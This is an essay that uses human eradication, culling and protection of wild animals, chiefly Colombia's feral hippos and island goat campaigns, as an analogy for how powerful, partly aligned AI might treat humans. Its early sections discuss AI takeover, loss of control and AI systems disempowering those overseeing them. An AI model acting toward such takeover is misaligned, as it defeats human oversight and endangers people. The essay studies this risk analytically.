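# How humans spare, relocate or exterminate animals, and what it suggests about powerful AI and humans

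## The question and the terms it needs

Humans can kill, move or protect most large wild animals, and have done all three. In Britain, trappers wiped out the muskrat, a North American rodent that had escaped from fur farms. According to the online magazine Information Matters, conservationists brought the mountain gorilla back from near-extinction in the 1980s to a population of around 1,000. Many more species live or die without anyone deciding what to do about them. People had overwhelming power over both muskrats and gorillas, so power cannot explain why the two fared so differently. The difference must come from what the animals did, what each course of action cost, or what the people in charge wanted and were free to do.

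This puzzle is an old one in wildlife management. It now also interests people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), because some of them fear that AI systems will one day have roughly the kind of power over humans that humans have over animals. If such systems only partly shared human values, would they exterminate people, confine them, or leave room for them? Nobody can observe the answer in advance, but humans and animals are the best documented case of one kind of agent holding lasting, overwhelming power over others. Agencies record how many animals they shoot and what it costs, courts give reasons when they stop a cull, and biologists follow some populations for decades afterwards.

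*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), covers the British colonisation of Australia as well as the treatment of animals. In Australia, settlers with stronger technology and organisation seized land and treated Aboriginal values as negligible. But the settlers and Aboriginal people were all human, with the same range of mental abilities. The gap between people and other animals is much wider, and people's treatment of animals ranges from extermination to costly protection.

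### The gorilla problem

Gorillas, elephants and tigers are physically stronger than people. *The Control Problem*, a page by the futurist group Transpolitica, lists three ways in which humans keep the upper hand anyway: technology (spears, tranquilliser guns, enclosures), strength of numbers, and cunning. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses the problem of control, which is how to retain absolute power over machines more powerful than ourselves. In a passage that Transpolitica reproduces, he observes that some ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell uses the term *gorilla problem* for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy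 and autonomy in a world that contains machines of substantially greater intelligence.

Russell considers the gorillas' position bad even though they are not extinct, because their survival depends on humans. The mountain gorilla's decline and later recovery both fit this description, since human conduct determined each. Russell also noted a limit of the comparison in *Defining Intelligence* (2017), which is that gorillas did not consciously design humans, whereas people are designing AI. People can therefore influence what they make, and Russell's *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), to a United States Senate subcommittee, describes a decade of research on how to use that influence.

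Writers on AI risk reach for other animals too, usually in a sentence or two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used gorillas in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), where, as Cocke recounts in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (2026), he remarked that their fate depends more on human beings than on the gorillas themselves. "We don't trade with ants" is a stock reply to the hope that a powerful AI would do business with people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, an imagined objector points out that humans have not killed all the cows, and Soares answers with the collapse in the number of horses after the car arrived. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, advises anyone curious about life under a more intelligent species to ask a chicken. In *Happy as Larry. Either way, AI will feed the chooks*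 (2026), the columnist Monte Dwyer, who grew up on a poultry farm, takes comfort from the same bird: battery hens are mostly happy, Dwyer argues, because only well-kept hens lay at the best rate. (A high rate of laying is weak evidence of happiness.)

If one bird can support both lessons, the comparison needs more detail than a sentence can hold. Grace (2023), a researcher who studies the future of AI, worries that people who invoke ants picture the case wrongly. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, and on Grace's account humans don't trade with them because they cannot communicate with them. Brock, in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), objects that the gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness but leaves open which capacities would give a machine that kind of power over people. Both objections are fair criticisms of the one-line comparison,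 and good reasons to find out what people have done to animals, on what grounds, and what they spent or gave up to do it, before drawing any conclusion.

### Partial alignment and AI takeover

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls an AI system *aligned* with some party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends, and *misaligned* if it pursues unintended ones. A system could also be *partially aligned*, with goals that include some of what humans value but leave out, distort or outweigh the rest. Suppose that developers want a system to look after people's wellbeing. It might care about health but give no weight to freedom, which would be an omission. It might aim to have people report that they are content, whether or not they are, which would be a distortion. Or it might care about people much as its developers hoped,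 but care far more about something else.

The extreme case of that last possibility is *slight caring*, a motive that gives the welfare of weaker beings a very small but positive weight against other goals. Researchers including Soares, Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a motive and how much it would help people.

*AI takeover* means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions and gaining effectively all power. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* narrows this definition by requiring that the AIs not be under the control of some other human group, so a general who stages a coup with AIs that obey him does not count. It also excludes power that the AIs acquired by payment or trade, if they largely kept their side of the bargain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual argument for worrying about takeover.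 Suppose that AI systems come to outsmart humans, that together they do far more thinking than humanity does, and that many of them pursue goals. If those goals conflict with human interests, the systems may prefer a world in which they are fully in control, and may disempower the people trying to control them.

Takeover is the extreme case of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system that copied itself across the internet and could not be recalled would meet that description even if it ruled nobody. Loss of control requires both the capability to undermine human oversight and a propensity to use that capability. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

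Alignment and power are separate. A badly misaligned system may be too weak to do much harm, and a system that had seized all power might still want some of what people want. The wildlife record is interesting because people are in roughly the second position with animals. They have great power over animals, and most people care about some of them in some respects, but will give up only so much for them.

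### What people do with a wild population

Six terms cover most of the possible outcomes. *Eradication* is the permanent removal of every wild population of a species from a defined area by a campaign with an end date. This definition comes from *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a feasibility study by the Australian government researchers Bomford and O'Brien, and is stricter than everyday usage. Many claimed successes fail the requirement of permanence alone. California's list of 27 "successful" programmes against insects included the oriental fruit fly, which the state claimed to have eradicated 15 times.

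The end date separates eradication from *continuing control*, which is killing or removing part of a population year after year to limit damage, without aiming to reach zero. A farmer who shoots rabbits every spring to save a crop is practising continuing control, and so, in effect, is a government that announces an eradication but sets no date for finishing it. Bomford and O'Brien quote the ecologist Graeme Caughley, who warned in 1977 that most attempts to eliminate populations end up as "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting", meaning that hunters take some animals each year and the population replaces them. Whether eradication succeeds can depend heavily on the setting. A campaign in Scotland removed an entire isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, but campaigns failed on the European mainland, where the species is widespread.

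*Extirpation* is the loss of a species from one region while it survives elsewhere. It can have any cause, whereas eradication is a deliberate campaign. Wolves are extirpated in Britain because none live wild there, though they survive across much of Europe, Asia and North America. The term would apply even if nobody had ever hunted them. *Extinction* is the death of the last member of a species anywhere. If a species lives in only one place, losing it there makes it extinct, as happened to the dodo on Mauritius.

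*Relocation* is capturing animals and releasing or keeping them elsewhere. Wildlife biologists call release elsewhere *translocation*. Rangers who trap a bear at a campsite and free it in a distant forest have relocated it, and sending some of Colombia's feral hippos to foreign zoos would also count. The term describes what happens to the animals, not whether any remain in the place they came from, so a campaign that caught every animal in an area alive and moved them all elsewhere would be an eradication carried out by relocation.

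*Coexistence* means that people and a wild population share land for the long term, with damage kept to a level that people accept. Herders coexist with lions when they pen their cattle behind thorn fences at night and leave the lions alone. Under coexistence, people mostly adjust their own fences, habits and expectations, rather than the number of animals as they do under continuing control. Real places mix the two, so people in a district that tolerates elephants may still shoot one that has killed somebody.

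### What the choice depends on

Four factors recur whenever people choose among these options: the harm the animal does, the cost of each option, the values of the people deciding, and the law.

Often nobody has measured the harm, even though it sounds like the easiest of the four to establish. Bomford and O'Brien found few reliable figures for the damage that pest animals do to farms or the environment in Australia; most of the information was qualitative, correlative or anecdotal. Decisions therefore tend to depend on how much harm people believe there is, which may be more or less than the real amount.

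The cost of removing an animal includes traps, wages and the loss of whatever people get from it. Australia's feral pigs, though a pest, supplied a lucrative export trade in meat. Eradication requires a large outlay at the start but, if it works, brings benefits that last indefinitely, while continuing control costs less in any one year but never ends. How the two compare depends on the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a decision-maker marks down future gains. At 10% a year, $100 of damage avoided thirty years from now is worth about $6 today. A treasury that uses that rate and a conservation charity that uses zero can therefore agree on every fact about an island's goats and still disagree about whether to eradicate or control them.

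Values and law are hard to separate in practice, because law is one way some people's values bind others. Many people dislike the killing of wild animals for moral, emotional or cultural reasons. When the United States Navy set out to eradicate the feral goats of San Clemente Island, off California, by shooting them from helicopters, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The navy was ordered to use only nonlethal techniques, which proved ineffective. The harm the goats did and the cost of flying helicopters had not changed, but the law had let the objectors block the shooting. Law can also favor extermination, as in New Zealand's national parks, where it makes eradication the goal of pest management whether or not managers can achieve it.

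### The fate of a species and the fate of its members

People can decide to spare a species and still kill a great many of its members. According to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, horse numbers fell by more than 80 percent from their peak around 1910. Yet horses were never in danger as a species, and plenty of people today keep them out of affection. Anyone who asks how horses fared therefore has to say whether they mean the species or the individual animals.

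Holding a wild population at a fixed size by culling can kill several times as many animals as eradicating it. Bomford and O'Brien report estimates that culled populations grow back by 20% a year for feral horses, 75% for feral goats and 86% for feral pigs. At that rate, hunters would have to kill 750 goats a year to hold a herd at 1,000, or 7,500 in a decade, and 1,000 goats would still be alive at the end. Eradicating the same herd quickly would take 1,000 deaths, plus those of any kids born before the campaign finished. This calculation is rough because growth varies with density and season, but it explains why some people turn to eradication out of concern for animal welfare. If eradication succeeds, the poisoning and shooting stop. A population can also end without any killing, if its last members grow old without producing young.

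All of this concerns animals that somebody made a decision about, and most animals are not in that position. The British campaign against muskrats caught about seven animals of other species for every muskrat, among them otters, native birds and thousands of water voles. The government had a policy on muskrats but none on water voles, which died as a side effect. Farmers who clear a forest for pasture seldom have a view about the beetles in it, and few people have ever thought about a particular species of plankton. Even when people want the animal itself, they may not make any decision about the species. Under *open access*, anyone may take a resource, so no one gains by leaving some for later. Each boat's crew decides how many fish to catch that day, and together those catches determine how much of the stock remains, though nobody chose that amount.

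## One population with every option open: Colombia's hippos

Colombia has the only wild hippopotamus population outside Africa. In 1981 the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar imported three females and a male from a zoo in the United States for a private menagerie at his estate, Hacienda Nápoles, near the Magdalena, the country's largest river. The menagerie closed after Escobar's death in 1993, and the four hippos stayed because they were hard to move. They now have more than 200 descendants. Colombian officials have tried or planned almost every option for dealing with them. They have shot one hippo, castrated others, tried to give some away and drawn up plans to kill dozens more.

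### From four animals to more than 200

*Rapid population growth and high management costs have created a narrow window* (Subalusky, Sethi and colleagues, 2023) lists the early counts of 16 hippos in 2006, 28 in 2009, 50 in 2014 and 75 in 2020. Hippos in Colombia have plenty of grass and water, no predators, and none of the long dry seasons that starve many hippos in Africa.

*Un megaherbívoro invasor al descubierto* (Moreno-Arias, Nova-León and colleagues, 2024) reports the first thorough census, carried out in 2021 and 2022 with binoculars, boats, drones and interviews. The researchers recorded 169 hippos and estimated a total of between 181 and 215, in seven groups. More than half lived on about eight square kilometres around Hacienda Nápoles. One small group lived far to the north. People may have taken hippos there, since an illegal trade supplies them to private estates as ornaments.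 Armed groups kept the researchers out of some wetlands, so the census may have missed some hippos.

Moreno-Arias and colleagues project growth of 8 to 9% a year, with the population reaching 1,000 around 2040 and levelling off near 1,250. According to Semana's *No hay recursos para eutanasia de hipopótamos y gobiernos no responden* (2026), the environment ministry puts the present population at 200 to 220 and expects 1,000 by 2035. Its present figure looks like a repeat of the 2022 census. Four more years of growth at the census rate would bring the population to roughly 250 to 300, which fits the national management plan's estimate of about 260. The ministry's 2035 figure is probably too high, because the census projection for that year is about 740.

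### The harm so far, and the harm expected

Hippos have injured at least three people in the region, one of whom now uses a wheelchair, according to MercoPress' *Colombia to euthanise hippos for the first time* (2026). They have also wandered onto roads and caused traffic accidents, but they have not killed anyone in Colombia. In Africa, hippos kill about 500 people a year, according to Noticias y Protagonistas' *Los animalistas entorpecen el plan de eutanasia de 10 hipopótamos en Colombia* (2026), a reprint from the newspaper El País. Africa has between 114,000 and 130,000 hippos, so that is about one death a year for every 250 hippos. At the same rate, Colombia's hippos would now kill about one person a year. The comparison is crude, because many of the Colombian hippos live on a single estate, but it explains why officials worry about the danger.

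Hippos graze on land at night and defecate in rivers by day. Their dung adds nutrients to the water, uses up oxygen and can kill fish. Biologists also expect hippos to displace native species in a river basin that is unusually rich in them. Subalusky and colleagues describe these effects as only beginning, so the ecological case for removal depends heavily on what a much larger population would do. Meanwhile, some residents earn money from the hippos, which draw tourists and have led to boat tours.

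### What each option costs

Subalusky and colleagues modeled the population by age and sex, then applied four methods to the model until less than one hippo remained. The table gives the cheapest successful version of each method, in 2021 US dollars.

| Method | Animals treated, starting in 2022 | Years to reach zero | Cost, starting in 2022 | Cost, starting in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castrating all males | 42, once | 44 | $0.53 million | $1.34 million |
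| Euthanasia by vets | 83, once | 1 | $0.61 million | $1.54 million |
| Contraceptive by dart | 83, every year | 45 | $0.85 million | $2.13 million |
| Contraceptive in feed | 83, every year | 45 | $4.59 million | $11.47 million |

Dividing the total cost by the number of animals gives about $12,600 per castration and $7,300 per euthanasia. Castration is cheaper in total only because females don't need treatment. A team has to catch each hippo, anaesthetise it, move it by helicopter and operate. The team also has to castrate nearly every male, because one bull can mate with many females. In the model, the population stops growing if the number of fertile males falls by 93% or if female survival falls by 9.5%.

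This explains how Environmental History Now's *We Are Running Out of Time to Control Escobar's Hippos* (2023) can call sterilising and releasing hippos the most expensive and least efficient option when it is the cheapest in the table. The cheap version assumes that vets castrate 42 males in one year, but Colombian vets had managed ten in about twelve years.

The model leaves out transfer abroad, which appears to be much more expensive. Scientific American's *Colombia's 'Cocaine Hippo' Population Is Even Bigger Than Scientists Thought* puts the price of sending hippos to India and Mexico at $3.5 million. The Bogotá Post puts the number of animals at seventy, so the price is about $50,000 each, nearly seven times the cost of euthanasia. Confinement within Colombia is also difficult, because keepers would have to sterilise every animal, build very strong enclosures and avoid crowding until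 the last one died, according to Sur's *El manejo de los hipopótamos en Colombia*.

In April 2026 the government set aside 7.2 billion pesos, about $2 million, to kill some 80 hippos, according to Mongabay's *Colombia announces plan to cull Pablo Escobar's feral hippos* (2026). That is about $25,000 per animal, more than three times the modelled cost.

### From the first shooting to the search for takers

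In 2009, when there were about 28 hippos, the environmental authorities had a male shot because he was aggressive and dangerous. Outdoor Life gives his name as Pepe. Because the public was fond of the hippos, animal rights activists in Colombia and abroad protested, and a judge banned the shooting of hippos over the objections of Colombian scientists. At the model's price, vets could have euthanised the whole population that year for about $200,000.

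With shooting banned, officials turned to castration in 2011, but money and practical difficulties limited how fast they could work. From 2021 they also gave 24 hippos a contraceptive vaccine, though nobody has shown that it makes hippos infertile for long. That same year, a lawsuit in the United States described the hippos as "interested persons". Biologists also disagreed about a cull. Enrique Zerda Ordóñez of Colombia's National University said in WISH-TV's *Colombia's 'cocaine hippos' must be culled, scientists say* that killing was the easy option but castration was the right one.

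In 2022 the environment ministry declared the hippo an invasive species. Colombian law allows "control hunting", which a 2015 decree defines as hunting to regulate a wild population when social, economic or ecological circumstances require it. Moreno-Arias and colleagues recommended using this power against all seven groups. The government instead adopted a plan in 2023 to sterilise 20 hippos by the end of the year, send some abroad and kill others, as Scientific American's *Invasive 'Cocaine Hippos' Are Being Sterilized in Colombia* reported.

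Transferring the hippos offended nobody, but it failed because nobody would take them. Officials approached seven countries and two international zoo associations. By April 2026 no country had agreed to accept any hippos, according to Scientific American's *Colombia will euthanize Pablo Escobar's invasive 'cocaine hippos'*.

### The decisions of 2026

On 13 April 2026 Irene Vélez, then environment minister, announced that the government would euthanise about 80 hippos, starting in the second half of the year. Minambiente's *Protocolo eutanasia hipopótamos* (2026) bases the plan on the control-hunting decree. Under the protocol, workers bait and capture a hippo, kill it by chemical or physical means, and dispose of the carcass. Jorge Moreno Bernal, a doctoral researcher in Barranquilla, told Scientific American that earlier governments had held back because "no one wanted to be the politician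 who ordered the killing of hippos." He thought a decade of publicity about the risks had since made the public more willing to accept the killing.

Opponents soon had an alternative from India. Vantara, an animal rescue centre founded by the Ambani family, the richest in Asia, offered to take 80 hippos to its site at Jamnagar and care for them for life. It planned to send a technical team to Colombia in June. *Vantara no se llevará 80 hipopótamos a la India* (Giraldo Zuluaga, 2026) reported that in September Vantara admitted it had never intended to take the animals to India. It proposed a specialised centre in Colombia or a move to Africa, but some researchers rejected both ideas.

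By then Colombia had elected a new president, Abelardo de la Espriella. In July the incoming environment minister, Fabio Arjona, ruled out lethal control and called for a "more intelligent" solution, according to *Hipopótamos de Pablo Escobar no serían sacrificados, aseguró ministro de Ambiente* (Pardo, 2026). A change in who was deciding was enough to put the plan in doubt, though nothing about the hippos had changed since April.

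Late in July a hippo appeared at Puerto Nare, on a stretch of river where 23 schoolchildren travel by boat every school day. Their case reached a judge through a *tutela*, a fast procedure by which anyone in Colombia can ask a court to protect a fundamental right. *Conceden tutela por hipopótamo que amenaza caravana de 23 estudiantes en Antioquia* (Muñoz Gutiérrez, 2026) reported in September that the judge upheld the children's rights and ordered Corantioquia, a regional environmental agency, to decide what to do about the hippos. A court ruling in 2009 had instead taken an option away from officials.

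On 18 November Arjona's ministry reversed course and announced that ten hippos living near settlements would be killed by chemical euthanasia within four months. They include the Puerto Nare animal and a group filmed crossing a road at night. Officials chose the animals most likely to hurt someone. A plan to shrink the population fastest would have picked young females, whose removal slows growth most in the model, or begun with the densest groups. The danger to people therefore seems to have changed the minister's mind.

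Money probably explains why the number was ten. Earlier in November the ministry had told Semana that it had no funds for euthanasia. The pilot phase has about 500 million pesos, or 50 million per hippo, and the next phase needs more than 8 billion, which nobody has committed. David Echeverri of Cornare, the regional agency that has managed the hippos for 15 years, does not expect a quick end even if the money arrives. He thinks the problem will be over when the dangerous hippos are gone and the sterilised ones have died of old age.

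Within days the ministry also called 13 Colombian zoos and wildlife parks to a meeting on 27 November to find out whether they could house some of the hippos, according to Las2orillas' *¿Ya no habrá eutanasia para los hipopótamos?* ("Will hippos no longer be euthanised?", 2026). The ministry has since said that the plan remains in force. Opponents had already gone to court, and by 4 December Cornare had received five *tutelas* against the killings. No hippo had yet died under the plan. One of the claimants' demands is that the agency identify and mark each animal it plans to kill. Echeverri replies that marking a hippo means capturing it and cutting a piece from its ear, and that staff already know which groups are dangerous. An online petition names the Puerto Nare hippo Selmo and praises its curious eyes and gentle behaviour.

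### The price of waiting

In the model, a ten-year delay multiplies the minimum cost of every method by about 2.5, because the population grows by 9.6% a year and each additional hippo costs as much to treat as the last. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting costs about the same as acting now. Euthanising every hippo immediately would cost $0.61 million, while the $1.54 million needed in ten years is worth about $0.59 million today. This comparison leaves out the injuries, the damage to rivers and the spread of the animals in the meantime, which are the main reasons for removing them.

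Colombia also had more hippos than the model assumed. Subalusky and colleagues started from 83 hippos at the end of 2021 and expected 210 ten years later. The census found roughly that many in 2022, so the right-hand column of the table better reflects what acting then would have cost. At $7,300 each, euthanising the 260 or so hippos alive today would cost about $1.9 million, more than nine times the figure for 2009. Sending them all abroad at $50,000 each would cost $13 million, if enough places would take them.

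Some options are no longer practical. In the model, a castration programme had to treat at least nine males a year to work on a population of 83, and at least 21 a year for a population of 210. Cornare has castrated 58 animals in 15 years, or about four a year. Contraceptive feed can work only where hippos come to be fed, and more of them now live along the open river.

Even killing would now take longer to rid the country of hippos. Scientific American reported earlier simulations in which removing about 30 hippos a year would clear the country by 2033. The ministry now estimates that removing 31 a year for 25 years would give a 49% chance of eradication in 2046. A population of 260 growing at 9% a year adds about 23 animals annually, so killing ten this winter, as planned, would offset less than half of a year's growth.

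## What it costs to remove the last animal

In most eradication campaigns, each animal tends to cost more to remove than the one before, because the survivors become harder to find as the population shrinks. The model of Colombia's hippos did not include this effect and used one price for every animal. A government with enough money to kill most of a species may still fail to eradicate it. The New Zealand ecologist John Parkes, whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, warned managers that an eradication campaign that kills 99% of the animals has still failed.

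Bomford and O'Brien proposed six criteria for judging an eradication in advance. They drew on campaigns against goats on New Zealand islands, coypus (large South American rodents) in England, and human infectious diseases. Three criteria determine whether eradication is possible, and the other three whether it is better than continued control. *Quantitative Decision Support for Eradication* (Gormley, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) still gives managers the same list.

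### What makes eradication possible

People must remove animals faster than the population replaces them, however few are left. If a goat herd grows by 75% a year, hunters have to shoot 43% of it every year just to stop it growing. Shooting also helps the survivors, because it leaves more food for each of them. Parkes (1984), in *Feral Goats on Raoul Island*, measured this effect on a remote New Zealand island where people had been trying to eliminate goats since 1937, with annual hunting expeditions from 1972. By the early 1980s the herd was almost extinct, but its productivity had risen by 77%. Females bred 1.08 times a year on average instead of 0.83, and the older ones had larger litters. About 19% of the goats escaped each encounter with hunters. According to Bomford and O'Brien, the survivors learnt to avoid both hunters and dogs, and the recovering vegetation made hunting even harder.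 They recommend removing a population as fast as possible, before it can adjust.

Eradication also requires that no new animals arrive. In Britain, campaigns succeeded against muskrats and coypus but failed against mink, even though mink breed more slowly. Mink travel much farther, and the ecologist Michael Usher suggested that this mattered more than how fast they breed. People can introduce new animals too. Feral cats are probably impossible to eradicate wherever residents keep cats as pets, and recreational hunters in Australia may have released goats to hunt.

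Finally, every animal that can breed must be at risk, even if it takes several attempts to catch them all. If some possums never enter traps and their young inherit the habit, trapping will kill the others and leave a population that traps cannot catch. On Kapiti Island, New Zealand, managers combined traps, poison and trained dogs, so a possum that avoided one method was still exposed to another.

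### The price of the last thousand goats

The best-known figures for a whole campaign come from Santiago, an island of 58,465 hectares in the Galápagos, where goats had stripped the native vegetation. Cruz, Carrion and colleagues (2009) report in *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* that their team removed more than 79,000 goats in under four and a half years for about US$6.1 million. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact count as 79,579. Removing the last 1,000 goats took a year and a half and cost $2 million.

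| Part of the campaign | Goats removed | Cost | Cost per goat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last 1,000 | 78,579 | $4.1 million | $52 |
| The last 1,000 | 1,000 | $2.0 million | $2,000 |
| Whole campaign | 79,579 | $6.1 million | $77 |

Removing the last 1.3% of the goats took a third of the money. The cost per goat kept rising within that last thousand, to more than $10,000 each for the final few. The team then spent another $467,064 on monitoring to confirm that none were left.

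Raoul is a twentieth the size of Santiago, but its last five goats also cost $10,000 each, and hunters needed 1,000 days of work to find and remove the last one. Costs rose much less steeply on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia. In one national park there, the first 164 goats that ground hunters shot cost about A$70 each and their last 18 about A$235, according to PestSmart, an Australian pest-control website. Those 18 were not the last goats on the island, so the figures leave out the steepest part of the rise.

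The high cost of removing the last animals is also a political problem. By the time each goat costs thousands of dollars to remove, the few that remain do little damage and hunters have almost no kills to report. Treasury officials who judge the campaign by this year's results will see a good reason to stop. If they do, the herd grows back and the earlier spending is largely wasted.

### What makes eradication preferable to control

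Managers need to be able to detect the last few animals to know whether an eradication has succeeded. Byrom and Parkes, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, point out that this is partly a statistical problem, because managers who find nothing must still estimate the probability that no animals are left. Suppose a manager thinks an island has a 50% chance of being clear, and that a survey would find any survivors 90% of the time. One survey that finds nothing raises the probability to 91%, and a second, independent one raises it to 99%. Each survey costs money, and no number of them will bring the probability to 100%.

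Eradication must also bring greater benefits than control, when both are discounted to today's money. Bomford and O'Brien give a hypothetical case in which eradication costs $16 a hectare each year for ten years and then brings benefits of $8 a hectare each year forever. With no discounting, the benefits repay the cost 30 years after the start. At a discount rate of 10%, the cost is worth about $98 a hectare today and the benefits only about $31.

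That example compares eradication with doing nothing. To compare it with continuing control, suppose the managers on Santiago had stopped at 1,000 goats and held the herd there. At 75% growth, they would have had to kill 750 goats a year. If each kill cost $200, an invented figure between the $52 and the $2,000 in the table, control would cost $150,000 a year forever. The value today of an endless yearly payment is the payment divided by the discount rate, which comes to $5 million at 3% and $1.5 million at 10%. Finishing the eradication, including the monitoring, cost about $2.5 million, so it is cheaper than control if the discount rate is below about 6%.

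The calculation leaves out the plants that 1,000 goats would go on eating, which is a reason to eradicate. It also leaves out the chance that eradication fails, which can change which choice is better. At 3%, if the attempt had a 50% chance of failing and managers then had to pay for control anyway, the expected costs of eradication and control would be about equal.

The last criterion is a suitable social and political environment. Landowners have to let hunters in, and the public has to accept the killing. Opposition can lead to a lawsuit, as it did on San Clemente. People may also object because they use the animals. In Australia, commercial hunters sell rabbits for meat and fur, and Aboriginal people hunt them for food. Bomford and O'Brien expect public support to be strongest soon after a pest arrives, before people get used to living with it. But support can last much longer. In a survey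 on Kangaroo Island, 94% of residents backed the eradication of feral goats.

### Islands and continents

In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (2022), Spatz, Holmes and colleagues compiled records of 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of the 1,227 completed attempts, 1,081 (88%) succeeded. The success rate on inhabited islands was 82%.

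These rates leave out 167 cases in which the animals were removed but later came back. Bomford and O'Brien's definition requires removal to be permanent, and counting those cases as failures lowers the overall success rate to 78%. The true figure may be lower, because managers are less likely to report failures. More than half of the attempts targeted rats, and the median island in the successful ones covered only about ten hectares.

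Spatz and colleagues counted outcomes but did not study their causes. Rats account for 135 of the 167 reinvasions. *Feral goat eradications on islands*, a review of campaigns that cleared at least 120 islands, attributes the failures mainly to a lack of political will, unsuitable hunting methods and missed survivors. All three do the most damage near the end of a campaign, when costs are highest and the fewest animals remain.

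People can also undo an eradication on purpose. In the Galápagos, fishermen have put goats on islands as a source of food, and a few have done so to pressure the national park in disputes over fishing permits. Protesters in 2004 displayed a sign threatening to introduce goats to Fernandina, the only large island in the archipelago that had never had introduced herbivores. In 2009, three years after Santiago was declared free of goats, somebody released six there. Monitoring the island and removing them cost $32,393, or about $5,400 a goat. The park responded by hunting goats across the whole archipelago, so that nobody would have a nearby supply.

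Eradication was far less successful on continents. By 1995, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent, despite many large attempts, although governments did clear native wolves from large parts of continents. That year, Bomford and O'Brien applied their criteria to mainland Australia. Goats definitely failed the criterion of no immigration, because domestic goats escape. Rabbits met it, since Australia is surrounded by sea, but failed on cost.

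When a cleared area has no sea around it, animals can move back in, and managers may have to go on paying to keep them out. At Yathong, a nature reserve in New South Wales, managers seem to have removed all the resident foxes from 20,400 hectares to protect a rare ground-nesting bird, at an initial cost of A$18,000. Young foxes kept arriving, so staff went on baiting the reserve and neighbouring farms at about A$16,000 a year. Within 14 months, keeping foxes out had cost more than removing them. Although the reserve might be mapped as an eradication, its budget looks like one for continuing control.

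### What better tools do to the cost curve

Helicopters mainly make the early part of a campaign cheaper. On Santiago, hunters on the ground killed 83% of the goats. On Isabela, a larger island nearby, helicopter crews shot 89% of them, and the team removed 62,818 goats in two years for $4.1 million. Carrion and colleagues emphasize that the cost per hectare fell from $110 to $9. Much of that drop occurred because Isabela had only about one goat for every seven hectares, while Santiago had more than one per hectare. The cost per goat fell only from $81 to $65, in 2009 dollars. Scattered goats usually cost more to find, so the cost per goat probably understates the improvement as much as the cost per hectare exaggerates it. The Isabela team also began with crews who had trained on Santiago, and some goats remained in the south of Isabela in 2011. On Kangaroo Island, however, shooting from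 helicopters cost A$363 a goat, more than shooting from the ground.

Hunters use "Judas" goats to find the last few animals, which are the most expensive to remove. They fit a goat with a radio collar and release it. Goats are sociable, so it seeks out others, and the hunters follow the signal and shoot its companions. The Santiago team improved on this with "Mata Hari" goats, sterilised females given hormones to keep them in heat for long periods and attract males. On Isabela the team released more than 700 Judas goats and checked on them 5,470 times. Crews shot 3,439 feral goats found with them and another 1,085 during the same flights. On San Clemente, trapping and helicopter shooting could not eliminate a population of more than 29,000, but Judas goats made it possible to remove the last 263.

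The method has since helped to clear Dirk Hartog Island in Western Australia. *The eradication of ungulates (sheep and goats) from Dirk Hartog Island* (Heriot, Asher and colleagues, 2019) concludes that an island's size and complexity are no longer a major obstacle. According to the Shark Bay World Heritage website, 11,133 goats were killed, and the last seven were collared females that had led hunters to the others. Judas animals are much less useful against more solitary species, such as feral pigs.

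Releasing sterile insects can reverse the usual rise in cost per animal as a population shrinks, because the method works better when the target is rarer. Breeders release sterile males, and wild females that mate with them have no young. Suppose there are 1,000 wild insects of each sex, each generation would normally be five times larger than the last, and a programme releases 9,000 sterile males per generation. Only one mating in ten is fertile, so the next generation has 500 of each sex instead of 5,000. Sterile males then outnumber wild ones by 18 to 1, and the wild population falls to about 130 of each sex, then to nine or ten, and then to none. In the twentieth century this method cleared the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, from the United States and Mexico, although the fly was back in Mexico by 2024. The method suits animals that breeders can rear by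 the million, but not wild boar, because few farmers would accept the release of nine sterile boars for every wild one.

A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. A drive that made females infertile could spread through a population while shrinking it, and the animals would carry it to mates that no hunter could find. Bomford and O'Brien's criteria would still apply. Any animals with DNA that resisted the drive would survive and breed, as trap-shy possums do. A drive could also escape across the sea. Brushtail possums are pests in New Zealand but native to Australia, so an escape could turn a local eradication into a threat to the whole species.

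### New Zealand's attempt on a whole country

In 2016 New Zealand's government launched Predator Free 2050, a programme to rid the country of its most damaging small predators by that year. Many native birds are flightless and evolved to freeze or rely on camouflage to escape predators that hunt by sight. These defences offer little protection against stoats. The programme's strategy until 2030, the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), targets rats, possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and now feral cats. About 40% of households own a cat, so the strategy calls for national rules to stop unwanted pets from replenishing the feral population.

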